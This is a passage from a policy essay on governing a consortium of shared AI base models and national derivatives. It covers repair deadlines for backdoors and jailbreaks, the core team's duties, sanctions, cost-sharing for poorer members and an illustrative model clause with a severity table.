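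A filter or a temporary shutdown is enough to protect people who use a derivative as a service. If the holder has also published the weights or given them to others, it should have to supply a repaired version too. Copies already in circulation will keep the defect, but the holder should not leave the defective file online for new users to build on.

A consortium should rely more on encouragement than on punishment to get defects reported upstream. A laboratory that finds a backdoor in its derivative may fear that reporting it will bring blame or an expensive test. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not in itself increase the notifier's liability. The consortium should promise the same and could also credit the finder publicly.

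A team that has disbanded can't carry out end-of-life duties. The government or parent institution should therefore sign the agreement alongside the laboratory, and the deposit with a custodian should be due when the derivative goes into service.

Military and intelligence derivatives should probably be exempt from the testing and publication requirements. Governments would refuse both, and nobody could check whether they complied. As in the two EU laws, the exemption should cover only derivatives used solely for those purposes. Their holders should still receive every fix, because withholding one would only make the derivative more dangerous.

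### What the core team owes in return

A government that accepts deadlines will expect the core team to accept some too. The core team's first duty is to keep fixing the old bases it has promised to support. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer may stop fixing older versions only if their users can move to the newest one free of charge and without extra costs for adjusting their systems. A holder that has to repeat its national training to move would face such costs. The Act also requires manufacturers to keep each security update available for at least ten years. A core team could easily do the same, because patches are just files.

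The second duty is equal notice. All holders should receive the same details at the same time unless the agreement sets out an exception, such as for a holder that has leaked before. If the core team chooses whom to warn case by case, it will eventually seem to favour somebody's allies.

The third duty is never to combine a safety fix with changes to the model's values or abilities. From December 2027, the European Union will require manufacturers to issue security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. Separation also has a legal advantage, because an update that changes a product's intended purpose is more likely to count as a substantial modification and so require a fresh assessment. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes the Commission's guidance because it reduces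 the risk that routine security fixes cause disproportionate work.

Strict separation is impossible with weights, because any patch slightly changes other answers. The core team can still make the patch from a frozen copy of the base and publish all the training material except the attack prompts. It should also run a values survey, a set of open-ended questions and the usual ability tests before and after patching. The open-ended questions are essential, since Milestone Zero showed that a model's survey answers can change while its behaviour stays much the same. If a change exceeds a published limit, holders should be free to refuse the patch and ask for more time.

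Somebody also has to decide how serious a defect is. If the core team decides alone, it can call a matter of taste "critical" and trigger a three-day deadline in 20 countries. The team could instead propose a rating and ask security staff from three members chosen by lot to confirm it within a day.

### Sanctions that don't leave the defect in place

The mildest sanction is publicity. The register would show that a holder had missed its deadline, and hospitals or other governments could take this into account. Publicity costs almost nothing and works best on holders that want others to trust their models.

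The consortium could also pause a holder's vote and stop merging its contributions. Stopping the merges could also help protect the base model, since an institution that doesn't repair its own model may not be checking its contributions either. But the base model would lose that country's data, which is part of why the other members joined.

Withholding later base versions is the strongest sanction that leaves the holder's existing model alone. A later base may contain a fix that the holder needs, so the consortium should withhold new abilities but keep sending patches for the old base. The sanction is useless if the consortium lets anyone download its bases.

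Even with restricted bases, the threat of exclusion may be weak. Suppose a repair costs $150,000, and a holder who skips it has a 50% chance of being caught and losing access to the next base. That base is worth only its advantage over the best free alternative, say $200,000. The expected loss from skipping the repair is then $100,000, so the holder saves money by doing nothing. If a common fund pays half the cost, the holder pays only $75,000, and making the repair becomes cheaper than skipping it. These figures are invented, but good free models exist, and they limit what a consortium can achieve by threatening exclusion.

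The sanctions should not include ending a holder's right to use its current derivative or disabling that derivative remotely, because either would break the promise on which members joined.

### Paying for poorer members

If each repair costs $150,000 and the base has two serious defects a year, each holder will spend $300,000 a year, and 20 holders will spend $6 million. For Taiwan, $300,000 would be 4% of the entire $7.4 million budget for its national model. A poorer country might stop maintaining its derivative.

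If the five poorest members paid nothing, the other 15 would pay $400,000 each. They have a selfish reason to agree, since an attacker can use the weakest public service to get help that the other 19 refuse. This argument is weaker for defects that harm only a derivative's own users. The case for sharing those costs depends more on solidarity, or on the fact that the poorer members' data improved the base.

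Much of the help could be in kind. A member with spare computers could run another's tests or retraining, and the core team could supply filters. Native speakers have to come from the country itself, so a small cash grant would do the most good in paying them.

A fund can also give holders less reason to keep their data, because they may expect others to pay for retraining. To avoid this, the fund could cover patches and tests in full but pay for retraining only if the holder had kept the data and recipe, or had a legal reason for deleting them.

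### A model clause

The clause and deadlines below are illustrative and don't come from any law, licence or Tapestry document. A "listed defect" is a defect that falls under the universal rules.

1. **Registration.** The holder registers each derivative before putting it into service, and names a contact who can act on a warning. It passes these duties on to anyone who receives the weights.
2. **Records.** The holder keeps the training data, recipe and tests while the derivative is in use, unless its law requires deletion. They may stay in its own country.
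3. **Repair.** After a warning about a listed defect, the holder meets the deadlines in the table by any method it chooses. It may extend the last deadline once, by 60 days, if its interim measures work and it publishes a plan.
4. **Openness.** The holder publishes its test results, but not the prompts. It reports defects in the base to the core team within 72 hours and respects embargoes, except where it has declared a conflicting legal duty on joining.
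5. **End of life.** The holder gives users 12 months' notice before maintenance ends. It deposits what a custodian would need when the derivative enters service.
6. **Core team.** The core team repairs every supported base, warns all holders at the same time and supplies fixes free of charge. It adds no other changes to a fix.
7. **Breach.** The members may publish a breach, suspend votes and contributions, and withhold new abilities. They may not withhold a safety fix, or alter or disable a derivative.

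The deadlines run from the delivery of a warning that includes prompts to reproduce the defect.

| Severity | Example | Acknowledge | Protect users of the service | Repair the weights or replace the model, and publish results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Attackers are using the defect, or it could help somebody kill large numbers of people | 24 hours | 3 days | 30 days |
| High | A reliable jailbreak for another listed harm, with no known attacks | 3 days | 14 days | 90 days |
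| Moderate | A listed refusal fails only occasionally | 7 days | 60 days | At the next rebase, within 18 months |
| Not listed | The model breaks a national rule or gets a local fact wrong | No duty | The holder decides | The holder decides |

These deadlines are much shorter than the usual delays in forked software, and they are realistic only because a filter or a shutdown counts as protection. The labour ministry would have met the first two for a high-severity defect, since it installed its filter a day after receiving the warning. It took 127 days from that warning to replace the model, so it would have needed the 60-day extension.
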